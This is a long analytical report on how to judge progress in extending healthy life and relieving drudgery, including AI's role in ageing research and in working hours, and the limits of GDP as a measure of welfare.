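Nagel also thinks that more life is better than less, without any obvious limit. Keats's death in his twenties seems tragic and Tolstoy's at 82 does not, but Nagel suspects this is only because people are used to lives of a certain length. If people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy.

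### Whether an endless life would lose its point

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that living forever would be bad. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who takes an elixir that gives her 300 more years without ageing. By the end she is so bored that she refuses to take it again and dies.

Williams distinguished desires that give people a reason to go on living, such as wanting to see their children grow up, from desires they have only because they are alive, such as wanting water. He called the first kind categorical. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, set out his argument in roughly these steps:

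1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy every categorical desire or lose interest in it.
2. After that, the person will either be intolerably bored or have completely new desires.
3. Nobody has reason to want a life of intolerable boredom.
4. Nobody has reason now to want a future in which they care about completely different things.
5. So nobody has reason now to want to live beyond that point.

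Critics have attacked most of the steps. Some projects never end, such as reading every novel while people keep writing new ones. John Martin Fischer adds that people can enjoy many pleasures repeatedly if they leave enough time between them. Christopher Belshaw observes that a person gets bored with *Hamlet* only if they remember the earlier performances, and ordinary memory fades.

A case by Jeff McMahan gives the fourth step some support. A twenty-year-old with five years to live can take a cure that gives them sixty happy years but changes their personality completely, and many people would hesitate. But that change is sudden, and David Benatar's reply seems decisive for gradual changes. He argues that small children grow into adults with quite different desires, and it would be absurd to say they had no reason to grow up.

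Williams's argument matters little to planners in any case. Elina, in his example, had 300 extra years, while a programme that succeeded beyond most researchers' hopes might add 20 or 50.

### Extra years after a full life

*Longevity* (MacLean 2024, *Journal of Practical Ethics*) raises a more relevant challenge. MacLean disagrees with Williams about boredom and accepts that a healthy 80-year-old has good reason to want to live longer, but he denies that living longer would usually make that person's life better. He argues that one more weekend at the beach is pleasant but doesn't change how good a life was, just as another portrait would not make Rembrandt a greater painter. He allows exceptions for new kinds of achievement, such as Manet's flower paintings from his last weeks.

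MacLean then compares two worlds with the same constant population. Everyone lives in good health to 80 in World A and to 100 in World B. World A has room for a quarter more births each year, and he thinks the younger people would make it livelier. He concludes that rich countries should not spend public money on extending the normal lifespan.

But MacLean's examples are all small additions. He says that stretching a two-week holiday to three months or a year would make it a different kind of trip. Twenty more healthy years could similarly make a different kind of life, with time for a second career or to know one's great-grandchildren. He also admits that people's idea of a full life depends on how long they expect to live. Most Americans now expect to see their grandchildren grow up, which he counts as a gain over 1900, but someone using his argument in 1900 could have dismissed that gain.

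MacLean's comparison is still useful because planners who use it have to say who gets the extra years. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan raised a similar question about cost in *Conservatives, Liberals, and Medical Progress* (The New Atlantis, 2005). He objected to medical progress with "no final goals or limits", because each advance raises people's standard of good health, so they want more. He cited colorectal cancer, where median survival had nearly doubled in a decade while drug costs had risen 340-fold. Callahan, then 75, wanted to stop expanding research on the main causes of death in old age and to spend more on frailty, disability and long-term care.

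A cheap drug that slowed ageing would weaken his argument about cost and reduce the frailty he worried about. But planners can act on his main point by writing down what they would count as enough.

Some people support longer life for its economic benefits instead. Danaher cites an estimate that delaying ageing by 2.2 years would be worth $7.1 trillion over fifty years, partly because healthy people can work for longer. He objects that this "longevity dividend" would be small if machines did most of the work. He argues that the better reason to want healthy years is that death and sickness are bad for the people who suffer them. Relying on the dividend would mean treating people's lives as a means to output.

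### Five measures and two treatments

People use at least five measures of progress in longer life.

| Measure | What it records | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | Average length of life | Health |
| Maximum lifespan | Age of the longest-lived person | Everybody else |
| Healthspan | Years in good health | Any value in years of poor health |
| Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) | Years, each multiplied by a weight for health | Who gets the years |
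| Biological age | A reading from blood or tissue | Whether anyone lives longer or feels better |

In QALYs, a year in full health counts as 1 and a year that is no better than being dead counts as 0. Suppose treatment A adds five years of life, one of them healthy, and treatment B adds three healthy years.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Added life expectancy | 5 | 3 |
| Added healthspan | 1 | 3 |
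| QALYs, if an unhealthy year counts as 0.3 | 2.2 | 3 |
| QALYs, if an unhealthy year counts as 0.7 | 3.8 | 3 |

Treatment A does better on life expectancy, and treatment B does better on healthspan. A's QALY total is 1 + 4w, where w is the weight given to an unhealthy year, so A scores higher than B on QALYs whenever w is above 0.5. Nagel would give an unhealthy year more weight than someone who values only activity. Neither treatment need change the maximum lifespan, and either could do better on a measure of biological age.

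Researchers usually get the weights from surveys, and the results may depend on how many respondents have the condition. A planner choosing between A and B should ask patients who have the kind of illness that A would prolong. If their answers are close to 0.5, the planner should report both totals instead of calling one option better.

Maximum lifespan is the least useful of the five measures. It depends on one person, and it can rise simply because more people reach old age and one of them is lucky. Jeanne Calment, who died at 122, still holds the record.

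### The gap between lifespan and healthspan

*Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States* (Garmany and Terzic, 2024) measures healthspan as health-adjusted life expectancy, which counts a year lived with illness or disability as less than a full year, depending on severity. The healthspan-lifespan gap is life expectancy minus healthspan. Worldwide, it grew from 8.5 years in 2000 to 9.6 in 2019.

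The calculation uses disability weights, so a gap of 9.6 years could come from 48 years with a condition that reduces health by a fifth. The gap therefore does not mean that people are ill for their last 9.6 years.

People also gained healthy years over the period. Life expectancy rose by 6.5 years and healthspan by 5.4, so about five-sixths of the gain was healthy. *Perceptions of "Healthy Life Expectancy" of Individuals With Diseases* gives life expectancies of 66.8 and 73.1 years for the start and end of the period. Using those figures, the gap between life expectancy and healthspan barely changed as a share of life, from 12.7% to 13.1%.

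The United States did much worse. American women gained 1.5 years of life and no healthy years, while men gained 2.2 years, 0.6 of them healthy. The American gap of 12.4 years was the largest among the 183 countries. These gains look more like treatment A than treatment B.

The newest estimates show the same trend over a longer period. Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026) found in *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap and contributing diseases* that the gap widened from nearly 9 years in 1990 to almost 11 in 2023, with increases in 203 of 204 countries and territories. *Catching Up on Mortality, Falling Behind on Disability* found that in poorer countries, deaths from infections and childbirth continued to fall while disability from mental disorders, muscle and joint disease, and sensory loss grew.

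Closing the gap between total and healthy life expectancy is a poor target, because a government could narrow it by letting sick people die sooner. Lesotho had the smallest gap in 2019, at 6.5 years, followed by the Central African Republic and Somalia, largely because people there die young. Comparisons between men and women have a similar problem. Di Lego, Nepomuceno and Turra (2025), in *Gender gaps in healthy life expectancy as indicators of inequality for disability*, warn that a single total can hide that women live longer but spend more years disabled. It is safer to report healthy and unhealthy years separately and aim to raise the healthy ones.

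### How far life expectancy can rise

In a 2024 study of the eight longest-lived countries, along with Hong Kong and the United States, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that radical life extension is implausible this century. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations has risen by only six and a half years on average since 1990, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that even in Hong Kong, the researchers expect just 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

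Two demographers replied in the same journal that researchers should not ignore more optimistic scenarios (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues* (2024)). Later studies support parts of each position.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, compared life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Between the 1900 and 1938 births, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. For people born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods put the rise at 0.22 to 0.29 years, and none forecast a life expectancy of 100 for any birth year. Some of the methods had underestimated earlier gains, but probably not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. More than half of the slowdown came from death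 rates among children under five, which are now so low that reducing them further would add little to life expectancy.

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, are more hopeful. They compared 450 regions of western Europe and found that after 2005 the slowdown was concentrated in regions where people already died younger. They call gains in the leading regions "remarkably stable", which slightly overstates their stability. Men's life expectancy there rose by 90 days a year in the 1990s and 77 in the 2010s, while women's annual gains fell from 60 days to 44. Still, life expectancy in the leading regions has not reached a limit, and other regions could catch up.

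Progress gets harder because an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would therefore give people about the same risk as those eight years younger have now, and add about eight years of life. Adding seventy years this way, which is about what Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan requires, would mean cutting death rates at every age more than 400-fold. Slowing the rise in risk with age would be far more effective.

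Researchers nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm by silencing one gene, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. Nobody has shown that anything similar works in people. Olshansky himself calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on slowing ageing. His evidence strongly suggests that ordinary medical progress will not take most people to 100, but it has little bearing on whether a new kind of treatment could.

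### How an ageing clock works

Most ageing clocks use DNA methylation, chemical tags on DNA whose pattern changes with age. In 2013 the geneticist Steve Horvath took about 8,000 samples from people of known ages and had a program find the combination of sites that best predicted age. It kept 353. In simplified form, the clock is a weighted sum:

reading = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + b₃₅₃m₃₅₃

Each m is the share of DNA copies that carry a tag at one site, and each b is a weight that the program learned. If a site has a weight of 40 years, a drop in its m from 0.60 to 0.55 lowers the reading by two years.

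An aging clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would be useless for testing drugs, because everyone born on the same day would get the same reading. Later designers therefore trained the GrimAge clock on the time until people died, and the DunedinPACE clock on how fast 19 measures of organ health changed in about 1,000 New Zealanders as they aged.

These clocks can predict illness and death, but a drug could lower a reading without slowing ageing. It might change the tags directly without repairing the damage in the body, as hair dye covers grey hair without making a person younger. It might also change the mix of cells in a blood sample, since some types of white blood cell have younger-looking patterns than others.

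Cell reprogramming is an extreme case. Scientists use a few proteins to turn adult cells back into stem cells. A fully reprogrammed skin cell reads near zero on Horvath's clock, but it is no longer a skin cell and can form a tumour if implanted in a body.

Trials in people have given mixed results. Waziry and colleagues reported in 2023 that when volunteers tried to eat 25% less for two years, DunedinPACE slowed by 2–3%, while GrimAge and another clock, PhenoAge, did not change significantly. In DO-HEALTH, a European trial in people aged 70 and over, Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues reported in 2025 that a daily gram of omega-3 slowed several clocks by about three or four months over three years. But the trial's main results, published in 2020, had shown no significant benefit from omega-3 for blood pressure, leg function, thinking, fractures or infections. The clocks may have detected a benefit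 too small for the other tests to measure, or one that makes no difference to people's lives. Only longer follow-up can show which is true.

Researchers should also name one aging clock before a trial starts. If they try forty clocks on a drug that does nothing, about two will show a "significant" change by chance.

### What trials and regulators accept

The FDA approves drugs for particular diseases or conditions, and in 2025 its published table of surrogate endpoints contained no ageing clock. Researchers who want to test a drug against ageing itself have had to find other outcomes. The planned TAME trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and record the time until each one dies or has a new heart attack, stroke, cancer, dementia or other major disease of age. Patients care about these outcomes directly. In 2025 the organisers were still trying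 to raise money for the trial.

Companies can also start with one disease. In January 2026 the FDA cleared Life Biosciences to begin a first human trial of partial reprogramming, in which a gene therapy is meant to make cells younger without turning them into stem cells. The trial is for people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. It could show that the treatment is safe and perhaps that it helps people see, but not that it helps them live longer.

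Researchers can test life-extending drugs faster in dogs than in people because dogs live shorter lives. In February 2025 the FDA's veterinary centre accepted that a drug from the company Loyal had a reasonable expectation of extending the lives of older dogs. This was one step towards conditional approval, and Loyal was also running a trial in about 1,300 dogs to find out whether the drug does extend their lives.

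### AI claims, from molecule to lived years

A claim that AI is extending life could be about any part of a long chain:

new molecule → change in cells → healthier animals → healthier people → more years of healthy life

In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a start-up that wants to add ten healthy years to human life, reported on the first two links in *Accelerating life sciences research*. The researchers used GPT-4b micro, a small model OpenAI had trained to work with proteins, to redesign two of the four proteins that scientists normally use to reprogramme cells. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised stem-cell markers more than 50-fold compared with the natural proteins. Treated cells also showed fewer signs of DNA damage.

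This is good evidence that AI can improve a protein. Reprogramming usually converts fewer than one cell in 1,000 and takes weeks, so a large improvement would help anyone who makes stem cells in a laboratory. But the markers show that cells are turning into stem cells, which a rejuvenation treatment inside the body must avoid, so a protein that scored higher on them could be more dangerous there. The DNA result is closer to the goal of such a treatment, though it also comes from cells in dishes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has invested in Retro, which is another reason to want other laboratories to repeat the work.

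Ying and colleagues went a step further in *Autonomous AI Agents Discover Aging Interventions from Millions of Molecular Profiles* (2025). Their AI agents searched existing data for treatments that lowered readings on ageing clocks. The researchers then gave one of these, the heart drug ouabain, to old mice, which became frail more slowly and had better heart function. They used the clocks well, to choose what to test, and then measured health directly. Ouabain is also poisonous at doses not far above those used in medicine, which a clock would not show.

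| Claim | What the evidence shows | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Retro's redesigned proteins | Stronger stem-cell markers and less DNA damage in human cells | Safety and benefit in animals and people; length of life |
| Ouabain, chosen by AI agents | Slower frailty in old mice | Whether it slows ageing in people; length of life |
| Rentosertib, for scarred lungs | Better lung capacity in a small trial | Survival; any effect on ageing in people without the disease |
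| Amodei's doubled lifespan | None, since it is a forecast | Every link |

AI may shorten the early links a great deal, but researchers running a human trial would still have to wait for people to age. They can get an answer much sooner from mice, because most laboratory mice live for two to three years. A study that began with middle-aged mice could show within about two years whether the redesigned proteins lengthen life, shorten it or cause cancer.

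## Judging progress in ending drudgery

Machines that take over unwanted work give people more time, as longer life does. A programme can count the hours freed within months, while gains in lifespan take decades to measure. But that count is not enough to judge progress, because people often spend the saved hours on other work and sometimes find that they valued part of the work the machine took over.

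### What is bad about drudgery

Drudgery is tedious or exhausting work that people do only for its result. The substitution test identifies it fairly well, since a clerk who copies figures from one form to another would lose nothing if the copying were automatic. Drudgery is usually unpleasant, and even when it isn't, it takes time from better things.

Making work less unpleasant does not necessarily reduce the hours it takes. A machine can make laundry much lighter work without shortening the working week, and a four-day week leaves a dull job as dull as before. Drudgery also occurs outside paid jobs, so a planner has to count unpaid work too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* warns against equating work with employment, and a parent who scrubs floors at home is working without an employer.

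### Keynes and the 15-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes famously predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. People would then have met their basic needs and could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, which he thought "quite enough to satisfy the old Adam in most of us".

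Keynes's prediction about income was roughly right, but his prediction about working hours was wrong. According to OECD figures, the average American worker worked about 1,800 hours in 2023 and the average German worker about 1,340, or about 35 and 26 hours a week over the whole year.

Keynes's two predictions could not easily both come true. If output per hour and hourly pay both rise eightfold, a worker who goes from 48 hours a week to 15 earns two and a half times as much as before, while one who goes from 48 to 40 earns almost seven times as much. People in rich countries have mostly ended up closer to the second case.

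One explanation for why working hours stopped falling is that workers had little choice. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. That may explain why low-paid workers still need long hours, but not why many highly paid people work them too. A second explanation, which Keynes partly foresaw, is that people also work to get ahead of others. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from needs they feel only because they want to be ahead, and he allowed that the second kind might have no limit.

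Keynes also hoped that people would stop admiring the love of money as a possession, which he called "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", and would value money only as a means to enjoying life. The experiments in which people earned more chocolate than they could eat give his view some support. But most people who work long hours want the money for rent, old age or their children. His criticism applies to people who say they have enough and still can't stop working for more.

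### What people get from work besides pay

People might also keep working because they like some of the work. In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog name four things besides pay that people can get from a job: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. They argue that a fair society should care how these goods are distributed, as well as how money is.

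The best reply is that none of the four goods requires a job. Someone can become an excellent cellist, run a food bank or coach a football team without an employer. Gheaus and Herzog's argument depends partly on how much time jobs take, because people who work full time have few chances to find these goods outside work. If AI cut the working week to 15 hours, their case for good jobs would weaken.

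Contribution may be harder to replace than the other three. *Good Work*, a reply to Gheaus and Herzog's paper, argues that they underrate it. It holds that, in most cases, people want work and the chance to develop themselves through it only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. A volunteer can contribute, but only while there is something useful left for a person to do.

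The philosopher John Danaher, who rejected the economic case for longer life, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid employment gives bosses too much power over workers, takes over their free time and leaves many of them unhappy, and that no individual can easily escape these conditions. He would therefore welcome machines that made jobs unnecessary, provided people had an income. In an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he discusses Gheaus and Herzog's four goods and objects only to paid work, not to human activity in general.

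Unemployment is the obvious evidence against him. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had unlimited free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books than before and walked more slowly. But they were also poor, and had lost their jobs in a society that expected them to work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb tried to separate these causes in *Changing Identity* (2014), using German survey data. They found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although little about their days had changed. Much of the harm seems to come from failing to do what others expect, and that harm might disappear if nobody had a job.

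That is encouraging for Danaher, although retired people have usually had a working life to look back on. His proposal also depends on institutions that don't exist. *The Philosophy of Work* describes the hard problem as finding substitutes for good jobs, which now produce the things people need and also give them income, company and a sense that they matter. Automating jobs provides a substitute only for the production.

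### Discoveries and wood stoves

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman worries about a loss that an income would not make up for. He describes regular fits of dread at the thought that everybody might lose their job, and asks whether automation would mean "an irreparable loss of value in human life".

The worry is easiest to understand in research. Suppose a mathematician has spent ten years on a problem that an AI system then solves in a weekend. She keeps her salary and her colleagues, and she can read the proof. But neither she nor anyone else can now be the person who settled the question.

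A common reply is that people still play chess and run marathons although machines are better at both. This is convincing for someone who wants to understand proofs or get better at finding them. It is less convincing for someone who wants to be useful, because nobody needed the chess player to win.

A better reply to Lederman's worry is that other people's needs usually matter more. Few medical researchers would want patients to wait ten years for a cure so that a human could find it. The worry is therefore seldom a reason to hold back a discovery, but people who lose the chance to make discoveries still lose something real, and a plan should record that loss. Only a minority would bear it, since most jobs offer little chance of discovering anything.

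Albert Borgmann found a similar loss in ordinary homes when he compared a wood stove with central heating in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984). The whole family cut wood, filled the box and lit the fire to keep the stove going, and it gave them a place to gather. Central heating provides the warmth without any work from them. Borgmann called this pattern the device paradigm. A device supplies a result and hides the machinery, so the activity that used to produce the result disappears. In this report's terms, he thought people had mistaken a constitutive means of family life for an instrumental one.

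Central heating frees a family from having to light a fire every cold morning, including when someone is ill, and they can still light one if they want to. Many of the people who carried the wood or cleaned the grate were servants, or women who had no choice, and they may not have remembered the stove as something that brought people together. Borgmann's defenders can answer that people tend to stop doing things once they are optional. A family that no longer has to cook together may always intend to and never do it.

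The same task can be drudgery to one person and worthwhile to another, so a planner should ask the people who do the work before automating it. A nurse might gladly give up typing notes but want to keep the ten minutes spent washing a patient, because that is when patients talk.

### Five measures of relief

| Measure | What it counts | How it can improve without less drudgery |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | Tasks a machine can do to a set standard | People go on doing them, or do other dull tasks instead |
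| Hours saved per task | Time for one letter, one test or one load of washing | People do the task more often |
| Total hours worked | All paid and unpaid work | The remaining hours become harder, or people lose jobs they needed |
| Intensity of work | Pace, breaks, number of tasks at once | People work more gently but for longer |
| Ratings of time | How people felt during each activity | People come to expect less |

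The first is the easiest to obtain. Benchmarks such as the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, directly measure what machines can do, but they don't show whether anyone has stopped doing the work.

The second is more informative, but it can also improve while total hours stay the same. A person's working week is

total hours = n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + … + N

where each n is how often they do a task, each t is how long it takes, and N is time on work that did not exist before, such as checking a machine's output. Technology lowers t. If it also makes the result cheap enough that people want more of it, n rises, and if the machine needs supervision, N rises as well. An employee with a 40-hour contract will usually fill 40 hours whatever happens to t, unless somebody changes the contract or lets them go home.

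Intensity and ratings have to come from the workers or from somebody watching them. Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed a rating called the U-index. Researchers ask people to go through the previous day and say how strongly they felt various emotions during each activity. The index is the share of time in which the strongest feeling was a bad one. Someone who is awake for 16 hours and spends three of them mainly bored, tired or angry has a U-index of 19%. Of the five measures, it comes closest to capturing what is bad about drudgery, though it would miss what somebody loses when they could have spent a painless hour better.

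### Washing machines and housework

Household technology is the best historical test of whether technology ends drudgery, because electricity, running water and domestic machines transformed housework, and researchers have time-use records from before and after.

The time saved per task was large. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) describes a test from the 1940s in which an American farm wife took four hours to wash about 17 kilograms of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with electric equipment.

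Yet Joann Vanek found in 1974 that full-time American housewives had spent about 52 hours a week on housework in 1924 and about 55 in the 1960s. By the arithmetic above, a family that washes six times as much laundry saves no time by using the machine, and families did start changing their clothes and sheets more often.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan gave the fullest explanation in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Higher standards were part of it, but she also showed that much of the labour saved by household inventions had been done by people other than the housewife. Stoves that burned less wood, and later coal, saved men from chopping it. Factory-milled flour saved them trips to the mill, but women then had to bake the finer bread that white flour made possible. With washing machines, women in better-off families did laundry at home that they had previously sent out or paid a laundress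 to do. When shops stopped delivering, the housewife drove to them.

Later data are less bleak. Valerie Ramey's 2009 estimates cover all women of working age, not only housewives. The women's time on housework and childcare fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 by 2005. Men's rose by 13 hours over the century, so the average for the whole population went up slightly.

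The larger fall in housework time came after most American homes had the main appliances. Women were taking paid jobs, having fewer children and leaving more of the housework to men or not doing it. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman reported in *Appliances and their Impact* (2004) that Australian households with more appliances rarely spent less time on housework. Greenwood and colleagues argue that appliances allowed married women to take jobs in the first place. The two findings are compatible, because appliances can make it possible to do less housework without causing anyone to do less.

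Cowan thought the machines had been of some use. A housewife in 1960 worked long hours, but she did not carry water or boil sheets over a fire, and her family was cleaner and better fed than her grandmother's. Total hours alone would not show this improvement.

Leisure also grew. Aguiar and Hurst found in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007) that between 1965 and 2003 American men gained roughly six to nine hours of leisure a week, mainly because they did less paid work, and women gained roughly four to eight, mainly because they did less housework. Keynes was right that leisure would grow, at least for that period.

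### AI and working hours

The best evidence on hours comes from Denmark, where researchers can link what workers report about AI to their payroll records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as software development, journalism and teaching. They compared how hours and earnings changed after ChatGPT appeared for workers who adopted chatbots and those who didn't. In the first version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they reported average time savings of 3%, or about an hour in a Danish working week. They found no effect on recorded hours or earnings and ruled out effects larger than 1%.

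*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the revised version, makes a slightly weaker claim, ruling out average effects above 2%. This still shows that workers did not simply take a 3% time saving as shorter recorded hours. Even daily chatbot users had no measurable change in hours. Instead, 85% of chatbot users said they moved saved time to other job tasks. Some of those tasks were new. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on work that chatbots created, including checking their output.

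Adopters may differ from other workers in ways the comparison doesn't account for, and payroll records can leave out what people do in the evening. The records also end in December 2024, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. An agent that finishes a day's work by itself could have a different effect from a chatbot that helps draft an email. But the result closely matches the household pattern, and a more capable system would not by itself change anyone's contract.

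Time diaries can record work done outside the office. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used American diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Exposure here means how much of an occupation AI could affect, not whether the diarists used it. Many of these occupations also moved to home working during the pandemic, which could itself have lengthened the working day.

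Ranganathan and Ye studied work intensity directly in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026). They spent eight months observing employees at an American technology company of about 200 people and interviewed more than 40 of them. Employees who used AI worked faster, took on tasks that had belonged to colleagues and worked into breaks and evenings, often without being asked. Many ran several AI tasks at once. The study had no comparison group, so the company might have become busier anyway, and staff at a technology firm may be unusually keen to use AI. The study is therefore weak evidence of how common intensification is, though it is good evidence of how it can happen.

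### Scientists with too many hypotheses

Scientists report much larger time savings than Danish office workers do. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 active researchers in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. The main result was a reported saving of nearly seven hours a week.

According to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), this average covers only the researchers who reported a net saving, about three quarters of the sample. If the others saved nothing, the average for everybody was nearer five hours, and lower still if some of them lost time by using AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. People are also poor at estimating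 how long a task would have taken without help.

Codreanu and colleagues found that most of the saved time went back into research. According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), nearly 30% went to producing more research, about 20% to experiments and data collection, and about another 20% to harder problems. Some of the rest went to checking AI output. Hall reports that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

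Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. This figure leaves out checks they made at the bench or in their heads.

In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. AI had made ideas easier to produce while experiments took as long as ever, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research. A scientist may be delighted to have more good ideas than she can test, so a longer backlog isn't drudgery in itself. But Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the ideas, though he suspects many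 are worth considering. If most are poor, sorting through them will be a new chore.

About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. If safer projects are also duller, a scientist could save seven hours but enjoy the rest of the week less.

### Following seven saved hours

Suppose a biologist works 50 hours a week. She spends 20 of them on work she finds tedious, mostly cleaning data and fixing code, and would happily hand it over. An AI system saves her seven of those 20 hours. She might go home earlier. She might run more experiments, spending four hours on planning and interpreting them and three on repetitive laboratory work. Or she might spend two hours checking the system's output and five preparing data sets she would not have attempted before, and find all seven hours tedious.

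| | Total hours | Tedious hours | Tedious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Goes home earlier | 43 | 13 | 30% |
| Runs more experiments | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| Checks output and prepares more data | 50 | 20 | 40% |

If a survey asked how many hours AI had saved her on her old tasks, she could truthfully answer seven in all three cases, even though in the last she has no less drudgery than before. The share of her work that is tedious is also misleading on its own. It differs little between going home earlier and running more experiments, but only going home earlier gives her seven more hours outside work.

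A university that wanted to claim it had reduced drudgery would need to measure:

- all the hours scientists work, including evenings and weekends, from diaries and not from memory
- how many of those hours they would hand over if they could get the same result another way
- how hard the hours are, including missed breaks and the number of tasks they juggle
- the hours of anyone who receives the extra output, such as technicians, students and peer reviewers

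The last item comes from Cowan's history. The housewives she describes ended up doing work that machines were supposed to save them, and a technician who has to test three times as many hypotheses could be in the same position.

The university should also give the system to a randomly chosen group of scientists first and compare them with those who don't have it yet. If weekly hours typically vary by about ten from one scientist to another, the university would need around 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a two-hour difference. Diaries from before the change would reduce that number.

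The university could fairly say that there was less drudgery if tedious hours fell, total hours did not rise, the remaining work was no more intense, and nobody else had taken on the tedious work. If the biologist spends her seven hours on experiments and finds a treatment a year sooner, that may be worth more than the time off she gave up, but the university should report the earlier treatment as progress against disease.

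## Judging technological progress as a whole

A technology can increase one good while reducing another. Suppose a country adopts AI widely, and over ten years incomes rise by a quarter, people gain a year of healthy life, and twice as many say they are lonely. A list of these three results keeps all the information but doesn't show whether the country has progressed overall. Combining them into one number gives an overall answer, but somebody has to decide how much loneliness a year of health is worth.

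### What GDP counts and omits

Most governments focus on gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. "Final" means that statisticians count a loaf of bread but do not count the flour in it again. They also correct for inflation, so that higher prices alone do not look like growth.

GDP leaves out most things that nobody pays for. It includes a nursery's fees but not the same childcare done by a parent at home. GDP also includes spending people would rather avoid, such as the cost of repairs after a flood. It does not show who gets the goods, or whether a country is using up its forests and soil to make them. Free digital services are a growing problem for GDP as a measure. If a patient gets a good answer from a free chatbot and skips a visit to the doctor, the patient may be better off while GDP falls by the doctor's fee.

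Economists have known about these limits from the start. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from those estimates, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026).

### The case for GDP

GDP is still a useful proxy, because richer countries tend to have more of most other good things. *Beyond GDP?* (2016), by the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, combined consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality into a measure of welfare. Its correlation with GDP per person across countries was above 0.9, but some countries were far from the trend. French income per person was about two thirds of the American figure, while French welfare was about nine tenths, because the French lived longer, worked less and had more equal incomes.

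Even the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP does not want to abolish GDP. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), credits growth with paying for hospitals, schools and infrastructure, and so indirectly with longer lives and fewer infant deaths. GDP figures also come out every quarter, while several of the group's preferred indicators are two to four years out of date. Prices give GDP a ready set of weights, because they show roughly what buyers will give up for one thing rather than another, though these weights favour the wishes of people with more money.

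A correlation across countries does not show that raising GDP will raise the other goods. Doctors made the same mistake when they saw that patients with shrinking tumours lived longer and inferred that shrinking tumours would prolong life. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP points out that GDP per person in Northern America grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, but healthy life expectancy there stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic. So although GDP is a reasonable guide to whether life is better in Canada than in Chad, it is a poor guide to whether a new technology has made life better for Canadians over ten years.

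AI could further weaken the link between GDP and household income. Growth has reached most households largely through wages, and if machines did most of the work, output could rise without wages rising. Governments would then need to look at household income directly rather than assume it follows GDP.

### What people are able to do and be

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to income as a measure because income is only a means, and proposed looking at what people can do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains his two main terms. Functionings are things a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or educated. Capabilities are the functionings a person has a real opportunity to achieve. Sen's term refers to people's opportunities, not to the "capabilities" of an AI system.

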